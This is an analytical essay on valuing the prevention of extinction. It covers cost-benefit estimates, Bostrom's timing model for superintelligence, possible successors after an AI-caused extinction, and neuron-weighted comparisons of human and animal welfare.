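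They then estimate that a set of measures against all three dangers would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, with at most $10 billion of that for AI safety and governance. They assume that the whole set lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest value in the US Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. About 80% of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the benefits exceed the costs even if nobody else counts. With inputs they consider more reasonable, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. The 0.1-point figure is a judgement, which they defend mainly by saying that it is a low estimate.

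Shulman and Thornley argue that a government shouldn't add the unborn to its calculations, because the longtermist argument for doing so demands too much. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, even a tiny cut in extinction risk justifies almost any sacrifice today. A government that acted on this would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to pay for things like sealed underground colonies, and voters would remove it from office. Doubt about whether the future will be good or bad is a further reason, which they don't mention. A government that based its policy on the value of the far future would have to reverse that policy whenever its forecasts of future welfare turned negative.

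They also argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one, because the most effective measures pass either test and each further measure reduces risk by less. In their example, a 1% risk is the product of two factors, and two measures each halve one of them. The first measure adopted cuts the risk by half a percentage point, and the second by only a quarter. The argument is plausible, but these numbers are invented.

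The main exception is what Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods, above all refuges in which a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. A refuge saves hardly anyone now alive, so nearly all of its value depends on whether the future is good or bad. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them on moral grounds. An average of $5 per American per year would raise $1.65 billion. This approach counts future generations indirectly, through the preferences of people now alive, and those preferences depend on how good people expect the future to be. In a survey they cite, 50% of respondents who had been prompted to think about long-term consequences judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share was 77% when respondents were told to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

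A measure can pass a government's test without being the best use of a donor's money. Some global health charities save a life for about $5,000, according to a discussion of Jones's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* ("ooms" are orders of magnitude), while Jones values a life at $10 million. Shulman and Thornley's measures cost about $80,000 per life if they cut the risk by 0.1 points, saving 5 million expected lives worldwide, or $16,000 if they cut it by 0.5 points. For a donor who counts only people now alive, and counts them equally wherever they live, global health may well be the better use of money.

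### Bostrom on existing people

The same restriction can also favour building AI sooner. Bostrom is best known for counting future lives by the quadrillion, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he adopts a "person-affecting" perspective, which counts only the interests of existing people. He leaves for later work an "impersonal" analysis, which would include everyone who might come to exist, and he also sets aside digital minds with moral status. According to a note at the top of the posted version, the best timeline all things considered also depends on other factors.

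His simplest model assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence arrives safely and medicine keeps everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they have about 1,400. Launching it at once with a probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. These limits concern average life expectancy, and he goes on to add safety progress, discounting and diminishing returns to long life. Suppose the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. With no discounting, the best delay is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, it is 9.4 years. Bostrom notes that from an impersonal perspective even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk, as he argued himself in 2003. Whoever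 leaves out future generations gives up that argument for patience.

Jones had found something similar in 2024, and his slides summarise it. He asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. If they are fairly averse to risk, they should accept 2% or less. If the AI also halves death rates, they should accept about 25%, since it matters little to a person whether cancer or AI kills them. His case for spending on safety doesn't contradict this, because it takes AI's arrival as given.

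Bostrom's model also shows how the sign can come back even when only existing people count. If they might live for 1,400 years, L depends on what those years are like. He gives life before and after superintelligence the quality weights q₀ and q₁, both positive by assumption, and the permitted risk becomes

x < 1 − (q₀ × 40) / (q₁ × 1,400)

This formula fails the −1 test from the last section. With q₀ = 1 and q₁ = −1, the limit is about 103%, so every launch seems worthwhile, even though a successful one would give everyone centuries of misery. The error comes from dividing an inequality by a negative number without reversing it. In the original comparison, (1 − x) × (−1,400) can never exceed 40, so no launch is worthwhile. An analyst who doesn't want L to be affected by doubts about the future should use present life expectancies, or argue separately that much longer lives would be good.

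### What the restriction costs

If people now alive have ordinary lifespans, a valuation that counts only them doesn't depend on whether the long-term future is good or bad. It also leaves out almost all the value that longtermists claim for reducing extinction risk. Bostrom values cutting that risk by a millionth of one percentage point at 100 million lives, but the figure falls to 80 if only people now alive count.

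Leaving out future generations also changes which risks take priority. Extinction becomes hardly worse than a disaster that kills 99% of us, whereas a longtermist who expects a good future may think losing the last 1% matters more than losing all the rest. For this reason, Shulman and Thornley expect nuclear war to become a higher priority. They cite a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war within a century, but only a 0.1% chance that it permanently destroys humanity's prospects.

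The moral objection is harder to answer. If survival would lead to vast numbers of miserable lives, leaving them out of the sum doesn't make them less miserable, and many people who see no need to create happy lives still think it wrong to create miserable ones. On that view, the analyst can drop H but not S. The restriction suits someone who thinks that only existing people count, or an official whose mandate is to serve them, but it is much less suitable for a donor who chose it because forecasting was difficult.

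### Detecting a change of scope

Some writers appeal to existing people when a critic questions the value of the future, and to future people when they need a large number. Shulman and Thornley warn against one version of this, in which an analyst calculates a cost per life-year on longtermist assumptions, then compares it with a threshold from ordinary cost-benefit analysis to argue for government funding. They cite a 2007 paper by Jason Matheny as an example.

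Millett and Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity estimate shows how much counting future generations can matter. With 10^16 life-years at stake, their formula gave a cost of between 12.5 cents and $1,560 per life-year, far below the $50,000 threshold that American health researchers often cite. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, at 40 remaining years each, about 320 billion life-years are at stake. The range then becomes about $3,900 to $49 million, and whether the programme meets the threshold depends on how high the risk is.

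Readers can use that total to check whether an estimate includes future generations. An estimate with more than about 320 billion life-years at stake is counting people who don't exist yet, unless it assumes great gains in lifespan. Even with lives of 1,400 years, the maximum is about 11 trillion life-years, roughly a thousandth of 10^16. Readers can also apply the −1 test to only the lives of later generations, since an estimate limited to people now alive won't change.

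An estimate that counts only existing people when it values a pause in AI development should also subtract the years of life those people would lose by waiting for better medicine. If it leaves those losses out because the pause protects later generations, it is no longer counting only existing people, and whether the long-term future is good or bad matters again.

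## Specifying what would exist after an AI-caused extinction

An analyst who counts later generations needs a figure for U as well as for H − kS. Estimating only the human future amounts to comparing humanity with an empty universe. That comparison may be reasonable for an asteroid large enough to end complex life, but it is much harder to defend for AI, because a system able to kill everyone might well keep running afterwards, with the Earth's resources available to it and nobody to stop it from spreading into space.

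### The candidates

The AI might not last long without us. *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (2026) suggests that machines will never become conscious and will remain tools, which stop working once humanity is gone. The AI part of U would then be close to zero. The argument rests on our not seeing machines colonising the galaxy, but we wouldn't see any if technological species were rare. A machine also doesn't need to be conscious to copy itself and travel.

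If the AI spreads, U depends on whether anything in its civilisation has experiences. On the total view, a civilisation without experiences has no value in itself. But an AI that has no experiences could still create beings that do, as in Greaves's case of the AI whose creations live very well. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, raise a worse possibility, that a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) creates many digital minds because they are useful and doesn't care how they fare.

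Wild animals might survive an AI-caused human extinction. Insects and spiders alone outnumber humans by at least 100 million to one, according to estimates cited by Brauner and Grosse-Holz. So far, humans have affected wild animals mainly by destroying habitat, which has reduced their numbers. Without us, their populations would probably recover and could last for hundreds of millions of years, which would be good or bad depending on the animals' average welfare. However, an AI that covers the planet with factories might leave no animals at all.

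One of the surviving species could eventually build a civilisation. The later it started, the fewer galaxies it could reach, because the universe is expanding. According to *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, a civilisation that arises 10 billion years from now could reach only 15% of the volume that we can. A delay of a few hundred million years would reduce the reachable volume far less. Extraterrestrials might also settle the space that we would have taken.

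Most of these candidates exclude one another. A later species is unlikely to get its chance while the AI still controls the Earth, and extraterrestrials can't settle a galaxy that the AI already holds. U is therefore an average over scenarios. Suppose the human future is worth 90, and an analyst who ignores L gives these (invented) figures for the world after an AI-caused extinction:

- a 15% chance of an AI civilisation with mostly good experiences, worth 80
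- a 10% chance of one with mostly bad experiences, worth −100
- a 55% chance of one with no experiences, worth 0
- a 20% chance that the AI stops and animals or extraterrestrials take over, worth 20

U is then 12 − 10 + 0 + 4 = 6, and the bracket is 84. If the bad AI civilisation is worth −1,000 instead, U falls to −84 and the bracket rises to 174. U can be near zero because large positive and negative terms cancel, so an analyst should report the scenarios along with the average.

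### Ana and Chris

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that other settlers of space would probably be worse than our descendants, judged by the values we would hold after careful reflection. Those values presumably depend in part on human culture and the human brain, so our descendants are more likely than another species or an AI to share them. Any spacefaring civilisation will have powerful tools for shaping the world to its own preferences, so we should prefer that those tools belong to agents whose preferences are close to ours.

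They give the example of two people, Ana and Chris. Ana thinks human settlement of space would be bad in expectation, so she should expect settlement by anyone else to be worse. If others would settle space after human extinction, then extinction would not leave the empty universe she hoped for, and survival looks less bad to her. Chris thinks human settlement would be good. He may think settlement by others would be bad, which strengthens his case for preventing extinction, or good but less so than ours, which weakens it.

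In a footnote, they turn this into a formula. In the notation used here, with R for the ratio of happiness to weighted suffering in the human future (H/kS), it reads

U = p × a × (H + kS) × (rR − 1) / (rR + 1)

Here p is the probability that someone else settles space if we die out. The factor a, between 0 and 1, compares the total amount of happiness and suffering in their future with the total in ours. The factor r, also between 0 and 1, says how much worse their ratio of happiness to suffering is. For example, let Ana expect H = 40 and kS = 60, while Chris expects H = 60 and kS = 40. With L ignored, the results are:

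| Case | Ana's U | Ana's bracket | Chris's U | Chris's bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody replaces us (p = 0) | 0 | −20 | 0 | 20 |
| Certain replacement on the same scale, r = 2/3 | −38.5 | 18.5 | 0 | 20 |
| Certain replacement on the same scale, r = 0.9 | −25 | 5 | 14.9 | 5.1 |
| Even odds of replacement on half the scale, r = 2/3 | −9.6 | −10.4 | 0 | 20 |

In the second row, Ana still thinks humanity's future is bad, yet she values preventing extinction almost as highly as Chris does. In the third, the replacements are nearly as good as we are, and Chris has about three quarters less reason to prevent extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that pessimists should become considerably less negative about preventing extinction and optimists moderately less positive, so someone torn equally between the two views should raise their estimate of its value. They think preventing misaligned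 AI from causing extinction is probably good even on the most sceptical moral view they can construct.

The formula assumes that r is never above 1. Several readers of the draft said they expect their considered values not to depend on being human at all, which brings r closer to 1. The derivation also assumes that optimists and pessimists would rank the possible futures in the same order. That is doubtful if Ana is a pessimist because her k is very high, since she will then rank futures mostly by how much suffering they contain, and Chris won't.

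### How much worse the replacement has to be

For Ana to favour survival, the replacement must be more than 1/p times as bad as the human future, or more than ten times as bad if p is 10%. That is a demanding condition for extraterrestrials or a later species. Late arrivals reach less space and so could do less harm, and evolution may have given them a concern for others for the same reasons it gave us ours. The human record is also mixed, since factory farming grew enormously while people were beginning to take animals more seriously.

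With AI, p may be close to 1, and then the replacement need only be slightly worse than we are for a pessimist to favour human survival. But the replacement might contain less suffering. Our descendants will probably want a great many living beings around them, some of whom will have miserable lives, whereas an AI pursuing only some unrelated goal has no particular reason to create any. In that case a is small. If a is 0.1, Ana's U would be −10 even if the AI civilisation contained nothing but suffering, and her bracket would still be −10. A pessimist who favours human survival on these grounds therefore has to believe that an indifferent AI would cause suffering on roughly our own scale. That is possible, because suffering can be a by-product of useful work and may take much less deliberate effort to produce than a good life does.

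Brauner and Grosse-Holz give pessimists another reason to want humanity to survive, which is that we might relieve suffering that already exists. They assume a 20% chance that the universe is full of beings or things we would care about if we knew more, and that in that case a quarter of altruistic resources would go to reducing their suffering. They also assume that 40 times as many resources go to altruistic aims as to opposite, harmful ones. Relief then takes up about 5% of these resources and the creation of new suffering 2.5%. They call the inputs wild guesses, and the result depends heavily on the 40 to 1 ratio. The two effects balance at 21 to 1, and at 10 to 1 humanity creates more than twice as much suffering as it relieves. Space settlers who think they are helping might also add to the suffering, for instance by multiplying populations whose lives are bad.

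### Whether an AI civilisation could carry the value

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) is optimistic about U. He accepts Bostrom's argument for prioritising extinction risk over faster progress when the threat is an asteroid that would end all intelligent life, with more than 10^23 future lives at stake. But AI systems that killed us would presumably go on to build a civilisation, and might settle the cosmos. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". He thinks it would be an absolute disaster for the 8 billion people now alive, but not a disaster on an astronomical scale.

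He then weighs those 8 billion lives against the people whom AI-driven medicine could save. Delaying AI by one year to cut extinction risk by ten percentage points seems clearly worthwhile to him, but delaying it by a decade to cut the risk by one point does not. He estimates that nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die during that decade, while cutting the risk by one point would save 80 million present lives in expectation. He also thinks the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it.

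In a comment below the essay, Denkenberger objects that this works only if the AI civilisation is worth almost exactly as much as the human one. The arithmetic supports him. If the human future holds 10^23 good lives and the AI civilisation is worth 1% less, replacement loses the equivalent of 10^21 lives, over 100 billion times the number of people alive today. The present generation would dominate the comparison only if the two futures matched in value to within about one part in 12 trillion. If the AI civilisation were worth 1% more, replacement would be a similarly enormous gain.

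Barnett replies that preventing a takeover today probably only delays the loss of human control, which gains us a period that is very short by astronomical standards. This can be written as a formula. Let X be the value of a future under lasting human control, Y the value of an AI civilisation, and g the probability that AI replaces us later even if we survive this time. Survival is worth (1 − g)X + gY and extinction is worth Y, so the difference is

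(1 − g) × (X − Y)

With X = 90, Y = 50 and g = 0.99, the difference is 0.4 instead of 40. Denkenberger accepts that eventual disempowerment is likely but points out that a 1% chance of avoiding it still leaves astronomical stakes. On the figures above, 10^19 lives would still be at stake. The delay could also matter if people used it to make the later AI civilisation better than the earlier one would have been, though Barnett wants evidence that any such improvement would last.

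Barnett's position is easier to defend if it rests on ignorance. Someone who has no idea whether X or Y is larger, and thinks errors in either direction are equally likely and equally large, can set the expected difference between X and Y to zero and count only the present generation. Barnett does say that nobody can predict effects over billions of years, but that limit on our knowledge doesn't support the idea that an AI civilisation would carry most of the value.

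AI systems may have no experiences, which directly challenges that idea. Barnett mentions Bostrom's phrase for such a world, "a Disneyland without children", and replies that the worry assumes, without justification, that biological matter has a special quality computers can't reproduce. He may be right that computers can have experiences, but that doesn't mean the particular systems that replace us will have them, or that the experiences will be good. Another commenter, Richardson, suggests that AI minds may be far stranger than ours, with experiences that come in brief bursts or stop when a task ends. Tremlett adds that some AI-related extinctions would leave no AI civilisation. For example, if someone used AI to make a biological weapon that killed everyone before AI systems could maintain themselves, those systems would stop running when the power stations failed.

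If these objections leave a 30% chance that the AI civilisation is as good as ours and a 70% chance that it is worth nothing, Y is 0.3X and the loss from extinction is 70% of the usual figure, before allowing for g. An AI civilisation could reduce the loss much further only if it were very likely to be about as good as ours.

### How much of our space others would take

If the AI stops, U may depend mainly on extraterrestrials. Regions they would settle whether or not we survive appear in both futures, so they cancel out when the two are compared. The comparison then depends on what share of the space we would have settled goes to them instead.

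*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* estimates this share at about 70%. The estimate depends on the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to a hypothesis the more observers like us it implies, and so favours a universe in which civilisations are common. They can't be too common, or one of them would probably have reached us already. Combining these considerations, the essay estimates that others will already hold 95% of the reachable universe by the time we arrive. If we weren't there, they would eventually take 70% of the remaining 5%, leaving the rest empty. In a comment, the essay's author allows anything from about 30% to 95% for the share that others would take.

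If the extraterrestrials are about as good as we are and the human future is worth 90, a 70% share makes U = 63 and reduces the bracket to 27. For a pessimist who values the human future at −90, U is −63 and the bracket is −27, so being replaced by equals makes our survival matter less but doesn't change whether it is good or bad.

This estimate is controversial because it relies on the self-indication assumption, which is itself controversial. The essay notes that several decision theories lead to the same practical conclusions without that assumption. It also cites Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, who draw no special conclusion from our existence and find that life is probably very uncommon. If so, extraterrestrials add little to U.

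*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping 2026) models self-copying probes that start at random places and spread at a constant speed. At a tenth of the speed of light, they would have filled half the universe by now if one galaxy in a million had ever launched them. Near the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. Under the self-indication assumption, which favours universes where many civilisations arise, the most likely filled share is about 63%, because civilisations also need empty space in which to arise. If we instead treat ourselves as a random sample of the observers who actually exist, our existence tells us very little about the share.

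This 63% applies to the universe today and is not a forecast of who would take our share. Kipping declines to extend the model into the far future, when fewer stars will form. He also criticises the better-known "grabby aliens" model for relying on a disputed account of how intelligence evolves. His own model assumes only that observers like us no longer arise in regions full of probes, which doesn't mean those regions are full of wellbeing.

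In *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, Riché (2025) discusses two hypotheses from his series. One is that other civilisations would eventually take most of the resources humanity would have used, and the other is that they would do about as much good with each unit. If both are true, little is lost when humanity fails to settle space, and preventing nuclear war or engineered pandemics matters less to a longtermist. Riché doesn't extend this conclusion to AI extinction risk. With no information about how aliens differ from us, we might treat humanity as a typical civilisation, but a misaligned AI doesn't belong to that group, and he expects its effect to be strongly negative.

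### Common errors

The most common error is to set U to zero without saying so. A formula does this whenever it multiplies the probability of survival by the value of the future and includes no term for extinction. Zero can be the right figure, but it needs a reason, such as "the AI has no experiences and creates nothing that does". If Brauner and Grosse-Holz are right that other settlers would be worse than us, an unstated zero makes survival look worse than it is to every pessimist, while to optimists it can make survival look either better or worse than it is.

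Analysts also count animals on only one side of the comparison. Suppose people's lives add 20 to the value of the human future and animals' lives subtract 30. The total is −10, so extinction looks preferable if U leaves out animals. But if wild populations would recover without us and their suffering would come to −40, that figure belongs in U, and the bracket is 20 − 30 + 40 = 30. If the AI would destroy the biosphere, U contains no animals and the bracket is −10. The opposite mistake is to count the wild animals that would outlive us but leave out the animals we farm or take to other planets.

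Some analyses put the AI civilisation on the wrong side of the comparison, or on both sides. Brauner and Grosse-Holz define human settlement of space to include settlement by an AI that has escaped human control, but later treat a misaligned AI as one of the alternatives to human settlement. Riché, following a comment by MacAskill, counts a takeover by an AI that survives as "no extinction". If extinction means the death of all humans, an AI civilisation belongs in U when it has killed everyone, and in H and S when people live on under its control.

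## Extrapolating from the welfare of people and animals today

With U settled, the analyst still needs H and S. The simplest forecast assumes that the future will resemble the present on a larger scale. For each kind of being alive today, one estimates the number of individuals, the weight of their welfare compared with a human's, and how well the average one lives, then adds up the products:

H − kS = Σ N × w × q

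N is the number of beings of one kind, w is their weight (1 for humans), and q is their average welfare, where 0 is a neutral life and 1 is a fully happy one. The analyst then scales each N by that population's expected growth. Since q is already net of suffering, anyone who changes k has to estimate q again.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a model of this kind for a civilisation like ours that spreads through space. A forum post, *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations*, multiplies the same three quantities for the beings alive now. Its inputs are the author's own estimates:

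| Kind | Number per human | Neurons each | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1 | 86 billion | 0.885 |
| Cattle | 0.2 | 3 billion | 0.333 |
| Hens | 1 | 221 million | −1.69 |
| Broilers (chickens raised for meat) | 2.3 | 221 million | −2.27 |
| Farmed fish | 28 | 10 million | −5.38 |
| Farmed shrimps | 28 | 86,000 | −8.77 |
| Wild birds | 6 | 483 million | 0.333 |
| Wild mammals | 39 | 200 million | 0.333 |
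| Wild fish | 124,000 | 10 million | −0.25 |
| Soil ants and termites | 19 million | 100,000 to 250,000 | −0.25 |
| Soil springtails and mites | 1.2 billion | 2,750 to 6,000 | −0.25 |
| Soil nematodes (roundworms) | 60 billion | 240 | −0.25 |

A value below −1 means that a year of such a life is worse than a fully happy year is good.

### People

The largest body of data on human welfare comes from surveys. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, uses a Gallup poll that interviews about 1,000 people per country each year. Respondents rate their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. National averages for 2023–2025 range from 1.4 in Afghanistan to 7.8 in Finland, with India at 4.5, China at 6.1 and the United States at 6.8.

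The ladder doesn't mark the point below which a life isn't worth living. If that point is 5, the average rating is below it in 46 of the 147 countries, including India, Pakistan and Nigeria. If it is 2, the average is below it only in Afghanistan. Questions about emotions partly avoid this problem, and the results are encouraging, since people report positive emotions more than twice as often as negative ones. But the poll measures how often people feel something, not how strongly. The positive list consists of laughter, enjoyment and learning something interesting, which may be much milder than the worry, sadness and anger on the negative list.

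Experience sampling asks people how they feel at various moments of the day, so it relies less on memory. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite an American study from 2010 with an average happiness of 65 out of 100, which is encouraging but comes from one rich country. They also point out that few people end their lives, with suicide accounting for 1.7% of deaths in the United States. This is weak evidence, because people with miserable lives may carry on for their children's sake, or because they fear hell or a failed attempt. Still, the suicide rate among people with depression is 10 to 25 times that of the general population, so suicide does become more common when life is worse.

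These data suggest that q is probably positive for humans, unless the worst-off suffer intensely enough to outweigh everyone else's welfare. The evidence that q will keep rising is weaker. Between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025, Helliwell and colleagues find significant gains on the ladder in 79 countries and significant losses in 41. But most Western industrial countries became less happy, and negative emotions are becoming more common in every region. Anthis notes that happiness in the American General Social Survey has hardly changed since 1972, apart from a dip during the pandemic, although the country has become much richer.

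### Farmed animals

About 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, according to Brauner and Grosse-Holz. Broiler chickens may spend their last two weeks in pain because their joints can't carry their weight. Pigs, hens and veal cattle often can barely move for weeks at a time. However, farmed animals usually have enough food and water, and breeding has made them less prone to stress than wild animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that the average life on a factory farm is probably worse than neutral.

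Experts disagree about some species. *Compassion by the Pound*, a book that Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite, puts caged hens and pigs below zero but cattle, free-range hens and broilers above it. The forum post puts broilers at −2.27, so the two sources differ on the sign for the most numerous land animals in the table's farmed group. There are more than two broilers for every person alive. Fish and shrimps have even lower values and are far more numerous.

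Extrapolating strictly from today means assuming that factory farming continues forever. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it more likely than not that factory farming will shrink or stop, as people come to care more about animals and meat substitutes get cheaper. But they concede that meat consumption per person has been growing for more than 50 years.

### Wild animals

Horta (2010), in *Debunking the idyllic view of natural processes*, argues that the typical wild animal is a newborn about to die, though most people picture an adult tiger or elephant. Many species are "r-selected", meaning they produce huge numbers of young and invest little in each. A bullfrog lays between 6,000 and 20,000 eggs. If the population is stable, only about as many young survive as there were parents, and most of the rest starve or get eaten. Many die before they can feel anything, but those that can feel have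 little time for pleasure before a painful death. Horta concludes that there is far more suffering than happiness in nature. The adults may not make up for this, because those of many small species live for only weeks or months (Center on Long-Term Risk, *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*).

*Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (Browning and Veit, 2023) disputes each step. Predators usually kill quickly because live prey may escape. Shock can also dull the pain. Rats exposed to cats become less sensitive to painful stimuli, unless researchers give them a drug that blocks opioids. Many kinds of everyday distress come paired with a reward. A hungry animal enjoys eating, and a cold one enjoys its den. Animals that die young may have had some of these pleasures too, and may not yet have been fully sentient. Browning and Veit add that a well-known 1995 model by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, which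 others cited as proof that suffering must outweigh pleasure, contained a mathematical error, and that the corrected version leaves the question open.

Browning and Veit's best argument is that suffering need not outweigh pleasure even if most lives are bad, because the survivors live so much longer. Their example, the Atlantic cod, comes from Horta. A cod can produce two million eggs, of which two become adults. Suppose that 10% hatch, that each young fish's suffering is weighted at 10% because it may not be sentient, and that each suffers for ten seconds before dying. The weighted total is 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days, which comes to about 230 point-days of suffering at the maximum intensity of 100 points. The two adults live for 16 years each, or 11,680 days together, and at a barely positive 0.1 points they accumulate 1,168 point-days. Pleasure exceeds suffering by about five to one (Browning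 and Veit report more than eight to one, which doesn't follow from their inputs).

The result depends on applying the 10% only to the young, which is reasonable if young cod feel less than adults. But if the 10% expresses doubt about whether cod feel anything, it applies to adults too and cancels out, and suffering then outweighs happiness by two to one. The result also depends heavily on the cod's 16-year lifespan, and adult springtails live much shorter lives. So the cod example doesn't settle the question for the small animals that make up most of the animal population, and Browning and Veit say that only measurement can. The forum post's author calls the −0.25 for soil animals a best guess and is very uncertain about it.

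### Why the neuron weighting reverses the sign

The hardest input to defend is how much an ant's welfare should count compared with a person's. The philosopher William MacAskill suggests neuron counts as a rough guide. Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals* reports his finding that, by this measure, humans outweigh all farmed animals by thirty to one, although wild fish have more neurons in total than we do. Another option is the square root of the neuron count, which narrows the gap between large and small brains.

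In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, a future in space has a positive expected value if each being's welfare is weighted by its neuron count, because happy people then dominate the total. Weighting by the square root of neuron count makes the expected value negative, because the suffering of the wild animals that settlers take with them then outweighs people's happiness.

For example, suppose a human has 100 billion neurons and an insect has 100,000. Relative to the human, the insect's weight is 0.000001 by neuron count and 0.001 by its square root. Suppose also that there are 100,000 insects for every human, and that q is 1 for the human and −0.25 for each insect.

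- By neuron count, the total per human is 1 − (100,000 × 0.000001 × 0.25) = 0.975.
- By the square root, it is 1 − (100,000 × 0.001 × 0.25) = −24.

Taking the square root makes each insect count a thousand times as much, and there are enough insects that they then outweigh the human. The break-even point is 4 million insects per human without the square root and 4,000 with it, so for any ratio in between, the sign of the total depends on the choice of weight.

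There are at least 100 million insects and spiders per human today, which is above both limits. At 100 million, the example gives −24 even by neuron count. In the forum post's figures, wild fish and soil animals together also come to about −76 times the total welfare of humanity by plain neuron count. The positive result in Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model therefore seems to need a future with far fewer wild animals per person. They do expect the ratio to fall, but they list the future number of insects per human among the low-confidence assumptions that could flip the sign. Settlers might well bring few animals if they live in sealed habitats, but they would bring many if they build ecosystems on other planets.

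Even a future without wild animals might be bad overall if welfare is weighted by the square root of neuron count. On this weighting, *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations* puts the total welfare of the farmed animals in the table at −2.48 times that of humanity. Weighting by neuron count itself gives only about −0.04 times.

There is little evidence for either weighting. The post quotes a report for Rethink Priorities by Adam Shriver, who found no straightforward empirical evidence that neuron counts reliably predict the capacities that matter for welfare. Both weightings are powers of the neuron count, with an exponent of 1 for the plain count and 0.5 for the square root. The exponent that best fits Rethink Priorities' estimates for various species is about 0.19, which favours small animals even more than the square root does.

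Some readers will doubt that nematodes feel anything, as one commenter on the post does. Excluding animals with fewer neurons than a shrimp removes nematodes, mites and springtails, but it leaves ants and termites, whose total welfare is about −9 times that of humans when weighted in proportion to neuron count. With all the animals included, total welfare becomes positive only when the exponent on neuron count reaches about 1.3, which means a brain with twice as many neurons counts about two and a half times as much.

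All these reversals assume that small wild animals have bad lives. If Browning and Veit's optimism extends to insects and q is +0.25, the example gives 1.025 when weighted by neuron count and 26 when weighted by its square root. The choice of weight then no longer affects the sign.

### When to use the method

Extrapolation starts from facts that other people can check, and better data would improve it. Pollsters interview thousands of people every year, but on most weightings total welfare depends on soil animals whose welfare nobody has measured. Reporting only the total hides this, so it is better to give separate figures for people, farmed animals and wild animals, and to calculate each with at least two exponents.

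The method also assumes that the future will contain today's kinds of beings in roughly today's proportions. Brauner and Grosse-Holz deliberately leave digital minds out of their model, although such minds could outnumber everyone else. They also note that the record covers only about 200 years of industry, while life on Earth may last another 500 million years. Someone extrapolating from 1900 would not have predicted factory farming.

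The method is most useful over a few decades, or for a future in which humanity stays on Earth and lives much as it does now. Even then, for wild animals it should count only the difference we make, which so far has mostly been a fall in their numbers. On the post's figures, with animals weighted in proportion to their neuron count, a 2% reduction in wild fish and soil animals would be worth about one and a half times the welfare of all humanity if their lives are as bad as the post assumes. If their lives are good to the same degree, the reduction would be a loss of the same size. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most views that care only about welfare would favour preventing extinction in an Earth-bound future. That is plausible if we go on reducing the number of wild animals and their lives are bad, but the post's author has since become very uncertain about what raises or lowers the number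 of soil animals.

An analyst shouldn't extrapolate from today's welfare to judge whether a future in space, or one that lasts millions of years, would be good or bad. By then people may have ended animal farming, redesigned wild animals or built new kinds of minds, and total welfare depends on which of these they choose.

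## Predicting the future from what its agents will want

If future people or AI systems can decide which kinds of beings exist and how they live, we can base a forecast on their aims instead of on today's populations. This means predicting what powerful agents will try to bring about and how much harm they will do in the process. On this approach, H is mostly happiness that somebody set out to create, and S is suffering that somebody wanted, accepted as a side effect or never noticed.

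### From strong tools to a good future

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that such a forecast comes out positive on most moral views that care about welfare. Their argument has five steps:

1. Future agents will have much more powerful tools than we do, so the state of the world will depend more on what they want.
2. Some of what they want will concern other beings.
3. These wishes will be like ours or unrelated to ours, but seldom the opposite of ours.
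4. Future agents will therefore spend more on making others happy than on making them suffer.
5. Deliberate effort produces far more happiness or suffering per unit of resources than accident does, so it will probably decide the total.

Better tools make it easier both to help people and to harm them. Someone who finds an injured stranger, for example, can now call an ambulance instead of carrying them home and nursing them. But it isn't obvious that anybody's wishes control the outcome. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, thinks humane values have only "a mild degree of control in the present" and would be surprised if they had much more later. Large companies and governments often produce outcomes that hardly anyone in them wants. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that future agents will probably also have better tools for settling disagreements.

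The second step is about what Brauner and Grosse-Holz call other-regarding preferences, which are wishes about the world that a person would keep even if the outcome made no difference to them. For example, parents want their children to be happy even if they will never hear about it. A soldier who wants the enemy dead out of hatred also has such a preference, while one who only wants the enemy's land does not. Competition might eliminate these preferences, since an agent that plans well can cooperate whenever that benefits it, without any real kindness. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that competition will favour patience rather than selfishness, because a patient altruist will also gather resources and try to survive in order to do more good later. This is a fair but partial answer, because an AI that wants only paperclips can be as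 patient as any altruist.

In the third step, "ours" means the preferences we would have after long and well-informed reflection. Future agents may come close to these because they will probably be more intelligent and have more time to think, and because technology might let them feel what another being feels. Their values could also drift at random, or a misaligned AI could take over. Even then, Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect aims unrelated to ours rather than opposed to them, because very few of the countless possible aims are the exact opposite of ours. The paperclip AI, for example, has nothing against happy beings. People today also resist cruelty more than kindness. If 5% of a population want to hurt some group and 95% object, fewer than 5% will do it, because the majority will pass laws against it.

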